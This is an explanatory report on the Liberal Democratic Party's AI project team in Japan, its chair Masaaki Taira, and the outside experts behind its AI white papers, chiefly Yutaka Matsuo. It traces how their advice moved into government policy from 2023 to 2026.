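# Masaaki Taira, Yutaka Matsuo and the outside experts behind the LDP's AI policy proposals

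## What was the LDP's AI project team, and whom did it listen to?

The AI project team was a group of legislators in Japan's main ruling party, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), who drew up the party's proposals on artificial intelligence in 2023 and 2024. Its full name was the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs. The party created it on 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and made the legislator Masaaki Taira its chair. The team questioned scholars, companies and ministries at hearings, and a working group of outside experts, most of them lawyers, helped turn the results into "AI white papers". These are party documents, not government ones, and bind no ministry. No scholar appears more often on the team's lists of speakers than Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, who from May 2023 also chaired the government's panel of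 outside experts, the AI Strategy Council.

Taira came to politics from business. He graduated in law from Waseda University in 1989, became president of his family's fruit and vegetable wholesale company in 1996, and headed Tokyo's junior chamber of commerce in 2003, according to the Digital Agency's *TAIRA Masaaki*. After entering parliament in 2005, he twice served as a state minister, the rank below cabinet minister, with briefs that included IT policy, space and regional revitalisation, according to the Milken Institute's *Masaaki Taira*. He was digital minister for 386 days, from October 2024 to 21 October 2025, when he gave the farewell press conference recorded in the Digital Agency's *平大臣退任記者会見(令和7年10月21日)* (2025). Under the next prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, the party made him head of its cybersecurity strategy headquarters, acting head of its digital headquarters, and chair of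 its subcommittee on AI and web3 (services built on blockchains), according to the crypto exchange bitbank's *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*. He still held the cybersecurity post in November 2026, when Kuramae and Ito (2026) interviewed him about attacks on Japanese companies in *【平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く（下）】何かあれば､政府は米フロンティアAI企業と緊密連携できるようになっている*.

Matsuo's career has been mostly academic. According to the CV in his slide deck *生成AIの進展と活用可能性* (2024), he received his doctorate in 2002, worked at a national research institute, spent time at Stanford as a visitor, and became an associate professor at the University of Tokyo in 2007 and a full professor in 2019. The CV also lists him as chair of the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2017 and an outside director of the investment company SoftBank Group since 2019. Matsuo chaired two government panels that followed the AI Strategy Council. The first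 was the AI study group, which from August 2024 considered whether Japan needed an AI law, and the second was the AI expert panel, which has met since September 2025. The expert panel held its seventh meeting on 26 October 2026, 日本時事新聞 reported in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

### How a party project team makes policy

The technology news outlet DIGITIMES traces the team to a fear inside the LDP that the government was reacting too slowly to ChatGPT. It cites a report in the newspaper Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun that the lead on AI strategy was passing from the ministries to the politicians. The party's own text supports this account. The government had issued an AI strategy in 2019 and updated it every year up to 2022, but for 2023 it planned only a chapter in a wider innovation strategy. Taira's team complained of this in its Japanese draft of 30 March 2023, the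 LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), and asked for a new national strategy and a single body to steer AI policy.

A project team has no legal powers. It works within the party's policy organisation, and the AI team comes under the Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society, headed by Takuya Hirai. The team's legislators hold hearings and agree on a draft. The Policy Research Council, which decides what counts as LDP policy, must then approve the draft before the team's leaders hand it to the prime minister.

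The first AI white paper went through this process in about three months. The party created the team and held the first hearing on the same day, 3 February. The draft is dated 30 March, a week after the last hearing, so the writing must have started before the hearings ended. A summary of 13 April, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), is no longer marked as a draft. A page by nishio, *AI web3 White Paper*, reproduces a post by Taira on the Policy Research Council's approval and a party news item on the final step. According to the news item, Taira's team delivered the paper to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at the official residence on 9 May, together with a white paper from a sister team on web3, which Taira also chaired.

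The influence of such a paper depends partly on who backs it. According to Washinmura's *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (2026), Taira told a conference in May 2026, "When I create a PT, it almost becomes national policy". He was speaking of a later project team (PT) on AI and finance. He had reason to talk that way while promoting a new team, so the remark is better evidence of his ambition than of his teams' results.

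Ministries also used the hearings to present their draft plans, so legislators could object before anything was final. The communications and economy ministries explained their AI guidelines for business to the team in January and March 2024. The Cabinet Office presented the government's basic plan on AI to the party as an outline in October 2025 and as a draft in December.

### The seven hearings of early 2023

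An annex to the March 2023 draft lists every hearing held up to that point.

| Date (2023) | Theme | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | AI policy in Japan and abroad | Cabinet Office; Digital Agency; Hiroyuki Sanbe (lawyer, Atsumi & Sakai) |
| 17 February | Japan's strategy in the new era of AI | Yutaka Matsuo (University of Tokyo); Kazuto Ataka (Keio University and Z Holdings) |
| 22 February | How to regulate AI | An association of firms selling AI contract review; Digital Agency |
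| 3 March | Progress and problems of AI; risk and governance | Joichi Ito (Chiba Institute of Technology); Kojin Oshiba (Robust Intelligence) |
| 14 March | Data and computing power | Hiroaki Kitano (Sony Computer Science Laboratories); Toru Nishikawa (Preferred Networks) |
| 17 March | ChatGPT, OpenAI and Microsoft; personal AI | Microsoft Japan; Koiti Hasida (University of Tokyo) |
| 23 March | World trends | Ren Ito (Stability AI) |

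Five of these speakers came from companies that build, sell or test AI. Four came from universities, though one of them, Ataka, was also a senior strategist at the internet company Z Holdings. The association at the third hearing had a direct stake in its subject, since its members sell contract-checking software. Matsuo's talk came second in the series, when the team was still deciding what to ask for. He explained, among other things, why larger models perform better.

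The annex lists only some of the people the team consulted. In the draft, the party says it sought opinions from experts "inside and outside" the team. It says many of them agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive foundation model (a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) in the short term with domestic resources alone.

### From Sam Altman to Shane Legg

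The hearings continued beyond the first white paper, with a further 34 meetings from 10 April 2023 to 10 April 2024. The party says it heard more than 80 experts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke at the first of these meetings. His widely noticed visit came eleven days after the date on the draft white paper, so it can have had little influence on the first set of proposals. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer NVIDIA, came on 4 December 2023. On 7 March 2024 Matsuo and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the pioneers of deep learning, appeared together at a session on government policy towards advanced AI systems.

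The subcommittee that later took over the work published a comparable list in the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). It covers 26 meetings between 23 October 2025 and 23 April 2026. The table below sorts both sets of meetings by kind of speaker. The first column covers the 33 meetings up to 21 March 2024, for which the party's list names the speakers. A meeting with several kinds of speaker counts once in each matching row, so the columns add up to more than the number of meetings.

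| Meetings with at least one speaker from | April 2023 to March 2024 (33 meetings) | October 2025 to April 2026 (26 meetings) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign firms, including their Japanese branches | 12 | 6 |
| Japanese firms | 13 | 10 |
| Industry associations | 3 | 1 |
| Universities and research institutes | 7 | 4 |
| Ministries and other national bodies | 14 | 15 |
| Local government | 3 | 1 |
| Copyright or creators' groups | 0 | 1 |
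| Trade unions | 0 | 0 |
| Consumer groups | 0 | 0 |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. Deloitte Tohmatsu, a Japanese partnership within a worldwide network, counts here as Japanese, and Robust Intelligence, which had a Japanese co-founder, counts as foreign. The table excludes the session of 16 February 2024, at which members of the working group presented their own draft law. Treating any of these cases differently would not change the overall results much.

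Most of the foreign firms in the first series were large American ones. OpenAI and Amazon Web Services came twice each, and Google, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Salesforce and Adobe also spoke. Among the Japanese firms, SoftBank and the telephone company NTT spoke about building their own models, and on 5 March 2024 two banking groups and two insurers described how they used AI. The SoftBank company that spoke is part of the group whose board Matsuo sat on. The local governments were the cities of Yokosuka and Osaka, the small town of Nishikawa and a consortium of municipalities. Scholars mostly came late, with nine of their twelve appearances between 31 January and 13 March 2024, shortly before the second white paper. The heads of the National Institute of Informatics and of two centres at the research institute RIKEN spoke in that period.

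The hearings of 2025 and 2026 reflected AI's spread into many fields. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke on 29 October 2025. Matsuo returned on 25 February 2026 for a session on overall national strategy. On 17 March, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, discussed what artificial general intelligence might mean for Japan. The first page of the party's new white paper includes his remark that the changes so far are only the opening of a tremendous transformation. Other sessions covered defence, self-driving cars, schools and data centres. A former chief of the armed forces' joint staff appeared alongside the data company Palantir to discuss defence. TikTok's Japanese office reported on Seedance 2.0, a video generator.

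A few meetings on this list had nothing to do with AI. The subcommittee also handles web3, and one session was about stablecoins and the taxation of crypto-assets. Two others had no outside speaker because the legislators were settling their own texts. A hearing can lead to a proposal quickly. On 26 November 2025, the subcommittee heard Akiko Murakami, the director of Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), on how to strengthen the institute. Three weeks later, it was considering one of these texts, a draft of emergency proposals for that purpose.

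The party released the new white paper on 19 May 2026 as part of a larger digital policy package (MLex, *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*, 2026). It has since reorganised again. A new headquarters for AI and digital society, led by Hirai, first met on 13 October 2026, where its first guest, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, spoke about the use of AI in cyberattacks (Akinai, *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取*, 2026).

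### Who wrote the text

The legislators who put their name to the white papers had help writing them. In the 2023 draft, the party thanks a working group of outside experts for a great deal of help in organising the issues and writing the text. Three of the group's five members were lawyers at large commercial firms: Hiroyuki Sanbe of Atsumi & Sakai, Atsushi Okada of Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, and Keiji Tonomura of Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu. A fourth lawyer, Masaharu Koyano, ran the secretariat. The fifth member was Takuya Kudo of the consultancy McKinsey & Company.

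Sanbe spoke at the first hearing and later helped write up what the team had learned. The firm's notice of the publication, *AI White Paper* (Sanbe, 2023), describes the paper as including recommendations made by Sanbe's working group. That is a stronger claim than the party's thanks for help. A law firm has a reason to advertise its partner's influence, but the two descriptions are compatible, and neither the firm nor the party says which recommendations began with the lawyers.

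The English version of the 2023 white paper leaves Kudo out of its list of the working group, which makes the group look as if it consisted only of lawyers. It also wrongly credits the three quotations on the opening page to members of the project team, when they came from people the team had invited. The footnotes in the Japanese draft attribute the forecast that AI would affect nearly all existing white-collar work to Matsuo, the line about an age of endless machine-made content to Ataka, and a comparison with the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet to Kitano. The April summary has the same three names. The misattribution matters a little for the history because it hides that the party let outsiders set the tone of its first page.

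The English list of the later meetings also misnames Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University who spoke on information law in January 2024, as "Ikkai". The Japanese annex has a wrong character in Ataka's given name.

The working group behind White Paper 2.0 has seven members. Okada and Tonomura remain, and Ikegai has joined. The others are a second lawyer from Tonomura's firm, a lawyer who runs the AI company AVILEN, a researcher at the Institute of Geoeconomics, and Takashi Asanuma, the former top official of the Digital Agency. Asanuma also spoke at one of the hearings, as Sanbe had three years earlier. Four of the seven are lawyers, so the group is less uniform than the first, and none is from McKinsey.

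### Did the lists lean towards industry?

Up to March 2024, companies made 37 appearances before the project team and scholars made 12. Firms or industry associations spoke at 23 of the 33 meetings in that period. In the later series, companies took part in 15 of the 24 meetings that had any speaker, almost the same share as before.

From February 2023 to March 2024, the lists of speakers include no trade union, no consumer group and no association of writers, artists or performers. Instead, the Agency for Cultural Affairs spoke on copyright and the Personal Information Protection Commission on privacy. The labour ministry is not listed either, although the team opened its first white paper with Matsuo's forecast about white-collar jobs and expected some workers to have to change occupation.

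By 2026 the party had filled part of the gap. On 16 April, one week before the legislators met to settle the text, the subcommittee heard from a body that manages the copyright in academic works, the publishing platform note, and groups worried about AI imitation of voices, which the list does not name individually. MLex reports that measures against the infringement of creators' rights became part of the party's AI agenda that spring, but a single late hearing is weak evidence that these groups were the cause. On employment, the subcommittee heard from the labour ministry and an economist, Daiji Kawaguchi of the University of Tokyo, but again not from a union. The party also asked the Consumer Affairs Agency to expand its advice desks for people harmed by AI, but neither the agency nor any consumer group is on the list.

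The party has not answered this criticism directly. The closest it has come is in the 2023 draft, which says the hearings were meant to collect information from leading AI experts so that the team could design suitable policies. On that view, the speakers were there to inform the team and did not need to represent anyone. This is a fair defence of the first seven meetings, when few legislators can have known what a language model was and the people who built them were the natural ones to ask. It is a weaker defence of the later meetings, whose subjects included jobs, schools and copyright, because a union or an authors' society would have known things about these that ministries and software companies did not.

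Although many of its guests were companies, the team proposed in the same draft that the government consider measures, including legal regulation, against AI that seriously violates human rights, endangers national security or interferes with democratic processes. Japan had until then relied on soft law, meaning guidelines that firms follow voluntarily. The team argued for regulation largely from the standpoint of business, warning that the Japanese AI market could become isolated if the country's rules stayed far apart from American and European ones.

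## What did Matsuo advise, and how much of it did the party adopt?

Matsuo told the AI project team on 17 February 2023 that Japan could respond to ChatGPT by building its own large language model, building services on foreign models, or getting people to use the technology. All three options are in the party's first AI white paper, though the party was less enthusiastic than Matsuo about a Japanese model. Only one sentence in the paper certainly comes from him. Most of the rest could just as plausibly have come from other speakers or the working group.

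### The talk of 17 February 2023

A copy of Matsuo's slides, *AIの進化と日本の戦略* (2023), survives on a third-party website. It looks genuine because the date matches the party's list of hearings and the party quoted one of the headings almost word for word.

Matsuo began by explaining why language models had suddenly improved. The progress rests on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017 that learns which parts of its input to draw on. Developers train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and afterwards it can pick up a new task from a few examples. Matsuo then described as "extremely important" the scaling law, under which accuracy keeps rising as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and Matsuo put its training cost between hundreds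 of millions and several billion yen. By April 2022 Google had a model with 540 billion parameters, in what Matsuo called a war of scale.

The scaling law is an observed pattern, and the slides don't explain why it holds. Matsuo came closest to an explanation when he discussed what a model learns from predicting words. He said that predicting the text of a mathematics book teaches it to handle mathematical concepts, and that predicting dialogue in novels teaches it something like a sense of what other people are thinking. Legislators were more concerned with the law's consequences. If scale improves performance, whoever has the most money, chips and data will tend to lead, and the party's draft of 30 March warned of a spiral in which the strong grow stronger.

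ChatGPT's success came from its training as well as its size. OpenAI had people write good answers and rank the model's own, then trained the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. Because ChatGPT rarely caused offence, the general public could use it, and users found abilities that surprised even researchers.

This led Matsuo to the forecast about white-collar work that the party later put on its opening page. His slide included two qualifications that the party left out. Matsuo wrote that nearly all such work would probably see *some* effect, and that people would notice changes around them in perhaps two or three years. He thought that search engines might disappear, that office software would change completely, and that developers could train specialised versions of ChatGPT for law, accounting or medicine. He did not forecast how many jobs would be lost. His claim about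 white-collar work is therefore modest, since it would count an accountant who uses ChatGPT to draft letters as affected.

Matsuo ended with the three strategies and gave reasons for and against them.

| Strategy | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Build a Japanese large language model | Some tens of billions of yen would buy something similar to ChatGPT, a cheap entry ticket given the likely impact | Rivals will be further ahead by the time it is ready |
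| Build services on foreign models through their APIs (interfaces that let other firms' software call the model) | Many localised applications will appear, and since the market is domestic Japan should at least secure this | Firms have to go on paying fees, as they do to Apple's app store |
| Promote use | Giving computers instructions in plain language could let Japan leap over its slow digitalisation, as African countries without landlines went straight to mobile phones | None given |

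Matsuo did not rank them. He told the legislators that competing would be hard, that Japan could still win with the right approach, and that the chance to enter would not last long.

### The case for a Japanese model

The slides did not make clear why Japan should start building if rivals would be further ahead by the time it finished. Matsuo gave a reason that April to the council on a "new form of capitalism", a panel on economic policy under the prime minister. He had been a member since 2021 and had described large language models to the council on 8 March 2022, almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

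His paper of 29 March 2023 for this council mostly repeats the February talk. It proposes the same three strategies for nearly the same reasons. The jobs forecast is a little bolder, now covering "all" white-collar work rather than "nearly all", within two or three years. Matsuo supported it with an American estimate that AI would affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80% of workers, and half of the tasks of 19%. The effect would be greatest in well-paid occupations that are hard to enter.

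In his paper of 25 April 2023, Matsuo argued that Japan should build its own model, though he conceded that it had almost no chance of winning in the short term, when OpenAI alone was receiving about a trillion yen from Microsoft. He compared the situation to the early car industry. Importing American cars might have made sense if Japan had considered only short-term costs, he argued, but by building cars from scratch, even poor ones, Japanese firms gained the know-how from which an industry grew. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Japan's carmakers developed behind import barriers and Matsuo proposed none for language models.

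He also answered the worry about rivals moving ahead. A country that stays one or two years behind can follow at moderate cost, because the leaders pay for the experiments that fail. GPT-3, for instance, was much cheaper to build in 2023 than in 2020. Matsuo compared this to a marathon runner who stays at the back of the leading group, sheltered from the wind. He thought being close would be enough because nobody had yet found the technology's most profitable use, the equivalent of online shopping and search for the internet. That use might be in medicine or public administration, where Japan has a lot of inefficiency to remove.

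Any given model gets cheaper to reproduce each year, but by Matsuo's own scaling law, staying a year or two behind the leaders gets more expensive if they keep building larger ones. Matsuo did not estimate how that cost would grow.

He asked the government for three things. One was computing power. Matsuo put the work of training GPT-3 at several hundred zettaFLOP (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations) and estimated that ABCI, a public computer for AI research, would need about a month for it. Taking 300 zettaFLOP as the figure, the machine would have to sustain

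3 × 10²³ operations ÷ 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

for the whole month. That is a long time for one training run of a model that was already almost three years old, especially as developers usually need several attempts and other researchers need the machine too. Matsuo wanted a successor to ABCI with faster processors, and more machines elsewhere in Japan, for some tens of billions of yen or more.

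He also wanted good Japanese training text from the broadcaster NHK, the National Diet Library and search engines. Finally, he wanted several developers to compete, with resources eventually going to those who proved most able. He also wanted a setting where their engineers could share what they learned.

### The advice beside the white paper

The dates limit what Matsuo's papers can have contributed. The party's draft is dated 30 March, one day after his first paper for the council and 26 days before the second. The party published its white paper in April, so where the requests in his second paper match it, Matsuo may have been following the party. He may also have made the same requests in person in February, but they are not on the slides.

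The last column below is a guess from each speaker's subject or business, because the party's list gives only themes and names.

| Subject | Matsuo | Party's draft of 30 March 2023 | Who else could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar work | Nearly all of it affected in some way | Forecast quoted on the opening page | Nobody: the party credits Matsuo |
| Foreign models | The least that Japan should do | First priority: build on them, or form partnerships | Microsoft Japan |
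| A Japanese model | Build one from scratch; entry is cheap | "In parallel", continued support for basic capability; no sum named | Preferred Networks, Stability AI |
| Wider use | A chance to leap ahead in digitalisation | Two chapters, on government and on business | Ataka, the Digital Agency |
| Computing power | A successor to ABCI and other machines (April) | More shared machines, with ABCI as the example; support for chip design | Kitano, Nishikawa |
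| Data | NHK, the Diet Library, search engines (April) | Public archives and Japanese text collections, also for foreign models | Kitano, Nishikawa |
| Competition among developers | Several rivals, then more for the best (April) | Nothing comparable | |
| Regulation | No proposal | Consider measures, including law, in three areas of serious risk | Sanbe, Oshiba, the working group |

Computing power is the clearest case where the party's proposals match Matsuo's advice but may not have come from him, since the team had invited Kitano and Nishikawa to speak on it. The party's draft also includes a technical argument missing from Matsuo's slides, that foundation models improve dramatically once training reaches 10²² to 10²⁴ operations. Matsuo's figure for GPT-3 falls in that range, but the party cited other research.

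Schools are a smaller example. Matsuo told the legislators that public schools in New York and Seattle had banned ChatGPT for homework, while other schools were teaching with it. The party asked for guidance on whether pupils may use such tools. Matsuo's slides on schools were largely reproductions of press articles, which were also available to the legislators and their lawyers.

Matsuo and the party disagreed mainly about how a country acquires know-how. The party expected Japanese firms and researchers to learn quickly and efficiently by making products with foreign models, while Matsuo expected them to learn by building a model themselves. They largely agreed on the odds of early success, though Matsuo's remarks in April were more pessimistic than those of the experts the party cited. He still thought an attempt was worth the money, and he said how much it would cost. The party listed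 what the American and British governments were spending but gave no figure for Japan.

A year later the party had moved closer to him. The LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) called for Japan to catch up with the large American general-purpose models while also trying smaller and specialised ones. It asked the government to support foundation models developed jointly by Japanese companies and universities. It also warned that a country unable to do its own research would fall behind in using AI and have no insight into the risks. Matsuo's argument may have contributed to the shift, but so may the models that several Japanese companies and institutes had released in the meantime, which the party called an encouraging sign.

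### The hearings with Joichi Ito and Yoshua Bengio

Matsuo came back to the project team twice before the second white paper. On 28 November 2023 he and Joichi Ito, by then president of the Chiba Institute of Technology, spoke on "Japan's winning path in the world". He returned for the session of 7 March 2024 with Yoshua Bengio. The party's list gives the titles and speakers but not what they said.

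Matsuo gave his view on the first subject at a roundtable four months later, which the magazine Japan Spotlight published as *AIは、人間の敵か味方か？* (2024). He said that the losing side in a game normally has no clear path to winning, because the leader uses each advantage to secure the next. The losing side can only keep making the best available move and wait for an opening. He had been more hopeful in February 2023, when he told the party that the new era gave Japan a chance to win.

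The session with Bengio matters more to the history of regulation, but its influence is harder to judge. Five weeks after it, the party wrote in its 2024 white paper that experts around the world were already warning of AI that humans could no longer control, with destructive results. The 2023 draft has no such passage. The warning fits what Bengio had been saying in public since 2023, and nothing like it appears in Matsuo's slides or papers. The party also named Bengio, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang as examples of the people it had consulted. Still, Bengio cannot have started the party's work on a law for the most powerful models, because members of the working group had presented their draft three weeks before he spoke. Five days after the session, he visited Matsuo's laboratory, according to Matsuo's slide deck *生成AIの動向と日本の展望* (2024).

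### Matsuo on risk and regulation

Matsuo has said more about AI's uses than about its dangers, which he has mostly treated as problems for engineers and lawyers to solve. In the February 2023 talk, he explained the "alignment problem" as a mismatch between what a model writes and what people want from it, such as when it produces harmful text. He presented it as a weakness of earlier models that ChatGPT's training had overcome.

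Matsuo gave more attention to risk once he chaired the AI Strategy Council. The Matsuo Institute's *３つの論点に対する意見*, a slide for the council's second meeting, in May 2023, puts risk ahead of development and use. It calls for a firm stance against misuse and crime, a review of what existing law covers and misses, and a system that can respond quickly to unknown risks. It does not propose a new law.

Matsuo spoke most fully on the subject at the roundtable of 4 April 2024. When the moderator asked about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, he replied that this was not a good place to start and that Japan should first make full use of the tools it had. The technical tasks he named for addressing risk were making clearer what data a model has learned from and building guardrails against dangerous or discriminatory output. He described the European Union as strict,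 the United States as focused on innovation, and Japan and Britain as balancing the two. He added that some governments were using AI policy for political display when they should be asking what was good for the economy.

Matsuo was more concerned about unclear rules than about missing ones, and gave two examples. In the first, a Japanese team trains a model on a cloud server in Singapore, and someone asks whether Singapore's copyright law applies. Lawyers answer that it might. Matsuo thought the real risk was close to zero, but that answer is enough to stop an employee who does not want to be responsible. In the second, a developer filters personal information out of the training data, but some may remain, and lawyers cannot rule out that the whole model counts as personal data. Matsuo wanted the government to set precedents through its own projects and get legal experts to comment on them,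 so that individual employees would not have to take responsibility for the decision.

This argument for legal clarity is compatible with both strict and loose rules. At the end of the discussion, he advised continuing the current policy. One week later, the party asked the government for a minimal legal framework for AI models with extremely large risks. This request went further than what its best-known adviser had said in public.

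By the summer the government was considering a law too. At the first meeting of the AI study group, on 2 August 2024, Matsuo said that Japan had to make AI safer through both technology and institutions, and balance responses to risk with innovation, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). He also read out a view that legal measures could start small as long as they did not come too late, but he was summarizing submissions from members of the AI Strategy Council, so this is not evidence of his own position.

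His later remarks as chair are more general still. At the AI expert panel's first meeting, on 19 September 2025, he spoke about competitiveness and said that Japan could hold its own with the right strategy (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要*, 2025). On 9 April 2026 he asked for a strategy covering (1) relations with the United States, middle powers and the Global South, (2) what Japan expects of each group at home, from students to banks, and (3) a systematic set of policy tools, with law as one tool alongside guidelines, qualifications, certification and subsidies (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回）議事概要*, 2026). Other members were more specific at the same meeting. Naoto Ikegai wanted continual improvement of the AI Act of 2025 as hard law, and Yosuke Okada of the AI company ABEJA suggested considering a duty to have AI systems, rather than people, ensure safety.

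Matsuo may have firmer views than these records show, because a chair has reason to hold back and official minutes condense what people say. The records don't show what he thinks of the proposal to impose binding safety duties, backed by penalties, on companies with high-performance AI, which a government working group made on 11 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞. The government has since settled the outline of an amendment along these lines, partly to guard against AI that escapes control, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which cites the news agency Kyodo.

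## How did the experts' advice reach the government?

The party put the experts' advice into white papers, which it gave to the government. The government also appointed several of the experts to its own panels. The papers' influence is harder to trace than these appointments, because ministries were already working on many of the first paper's recommendations when Prime Minister Kishida received it.

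### The sequence in spring 2023

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Date of the party's draft white paper, marked strictly confidential |
| 10 April | Kishida meets Sam Altman |
| 13 April | Date of the party's summary, no longer marked as a draft |
| 24 April | First meeting of the ministries' AI Strategy Team |
| 29–30 April | Digital ministers of the G7, which Japan chairs that year, meet in Takasaki |
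| 9 May | Taira's team delivers the white paper; Kishida announces the AI Strategy Council |
| 11 May | The council's first meeting |
| 19–21 May | G7 summit in Hiroshima |
| 26 May | The council issues its provisional list of issues |

The AI Strategy Team was a group of officials under Hideki Murai, a special adviser to the prime minister. The ministries had their own reasons for creating it, though the party had also asked for a single body to steer AI policy. The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, which relays a report in the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, links the team to the growing use of ChatGPT inside the ministries and to worries about confidential information. The team's first meeting lasted 25 minutes, and the white paper was not on the agenda. The officials discussed precautions for using ChatGPT, examples of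 its use and preparations for the G7 ministers' meeting, according to the minutes, *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023).

Kishida announced the council on the day of the delivery, but at a separate event, a discussion with six younger people who worked on AI (Jiji Press, *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で―岸田首相*, 2023). The council met two days later with eight expert members, a chair and a prepared list of topics. The government could hardly have arranged all this in two days, so it must have decided on the council before the formal delivery. If the white paper influenced that decision, it did so through the draft and the party's contacts with ministries in March and April.

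The party has claimed a good deal of credit. In *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), its urgent proposals on AI safety of 14 December, it said the white paper, "among other things", had triggered the council, the Strategy Team and Kishida's G7 initiative on AI. In April 2024 it wrote that its recommendations "have largely been realized or are being implemented" (Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024 New Strategies in Stage II*, 2024). In the full Japanese text of the 2024 paper, it called the first paper the Big Bang of Japanese AI. These are the party's assessments of its own work, and they don't separate what the government did because of the paper from what it would have done anyway.

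### What the council took up

The council's list, *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), covers risks, use and development. It names seven risks: leaks of confidential or personal information, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, misuse in schools, copyright infringement and unemployment. The party had raised most of these subjects in March, but so had newspapers and foreign governments, so the overlap is weak evidence of the party's influence.

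Some of the wording is stronger evidence that ideas moved from the party to the council. The minutes of the first meeting, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), do not name the speakers, but the remarks follow the order of the membership list, with the chair last. At the position of Atsushi Okada, the council's only lawyer and one of the white paper's drafters, the speaker argued that sensible legislation need not hold back innovation and singled out human rights, national security and democracy, the same three areas as the party's draft. At Hiroaki Kitano's position, the speaker repeated Kitano's comparison from the party's opening page. The council's list opens with a shorter version, which mentions the combustion engine and the internet but not the semiconductor. The comparison is common, so the three areas are better evidence.

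The council's position on Japanese models was closer to Matsuo's than to that of the party, which had put foreign models first. The council wanted Japan to develop its own basic capability as quickly as possible, and said computing power and data were the most important things for the government to provide. It argued that a country that took no part in development would struggle to understand the technical risks. A similar remark appears in the minutes in the place of Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, who is not known to have worked with the party team by then. The party made the same argument in its 2024 white paper, so ideas may also have passed from the council to the party.

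### Five recommendations and their results

The table compares five of the party's March 2023 requests with what followed. Most of the dates up to May 2024 come from a timeline in Matsuo's slides *生成AIの産業における可能性* (2024), and most of the later dates come from the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026).

| Party's request | Government action | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| A central body and a new national strategy | AI Strategy Team and AI Strategy Council (spring 2023); AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister (September 2025); basic plan (December 2025, revised July 2026) | Use of ChatGPT in ministries; G7 preparations |
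| More shared computing power | Over 40 billion yen in fiscal 2023; subsidies to companies; GENIAC, a programme supporting developers of generative AI (February 2024) | Money the economy ministry already had |
| Public archives and Japanese text for training | Action plan on training data (November 2023) | A state research institute's existing collections |
| Guidelines for firms and schools | School guidelines (2023); AI Guidelines for Business (April 2024) | Earlier ministry guidelines; work under way at the education ministry |
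| An active part in international rules | Hiroshima AI Process (from May 2023) | Japan's G7 presidency |

The government took longest to fulfil the party's request for a central body. The council could advise but not direct ministries, and in 2023 it left the government's existing AI strategy in place. In early 2025 the government's own experts still asked in *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025) for a stronger central command. The AI Act of 2025 then created a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, which first met on 12 September 2025. In April 2026 Akiko Murakami of AISI and Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC told the AI expert panel that the central command still needed strengthening.

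The timing suggests that the plans for more computing power came from the economy ministry rather than the party's white paper. At the council's first meeting, the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, submitted a statement promising to expand ABCI and support private companies. The first money was to come from a supplementary budget for the fiscal year that had ended on 31 March, so parliament must have approved it before the party finished its white paper. The paper may still have helped the ministry win more money later.

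The evidence that the party influenced policy on data and guidelines is mixed. The communications minister told the same meeting that the ministry's research institute, NICT, already had large amounts of Japanese text, and the education ministry was already consulting experts on generative AI in schools. But the council did continue to work on both subjects. It received an outline of the business guidelines on 8 September 2023 and the first action plan on training data on 7 November. The work on data was still unfinished two years later, when Naoto Ikegai urged the AI expert panel to make the National Diet Library part of the country's data infrastructure (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要*, 2025).

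The party can claim the least credit for international rules. Japan was due to chair the G7 regardless of what the party wrote, and officials were preparing the AI items before the white paper reached Kishida. At the summit, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, under which it agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Leaders endorsed the full framework on 6 December 2023. By November 2025, a group of countries and regions supporting the process had 58 members, according to the foreign ministry.

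### The money

Matsuo put the government's AI-related budget for fiscal 2024 at 164.09 billion yen, 44% more than the year before. The government paid between a third and a half of major companies' costs for building AI computing facilities.

Matsuo compared this with Singapore's plan to spend one billion Singapore dollars, or about 112 billion yen, over five years. Japan was spending more than that in a single year, but Singapore's economy is much smaller. The size of an "AI-related" budget also depends heavily on what officials count.

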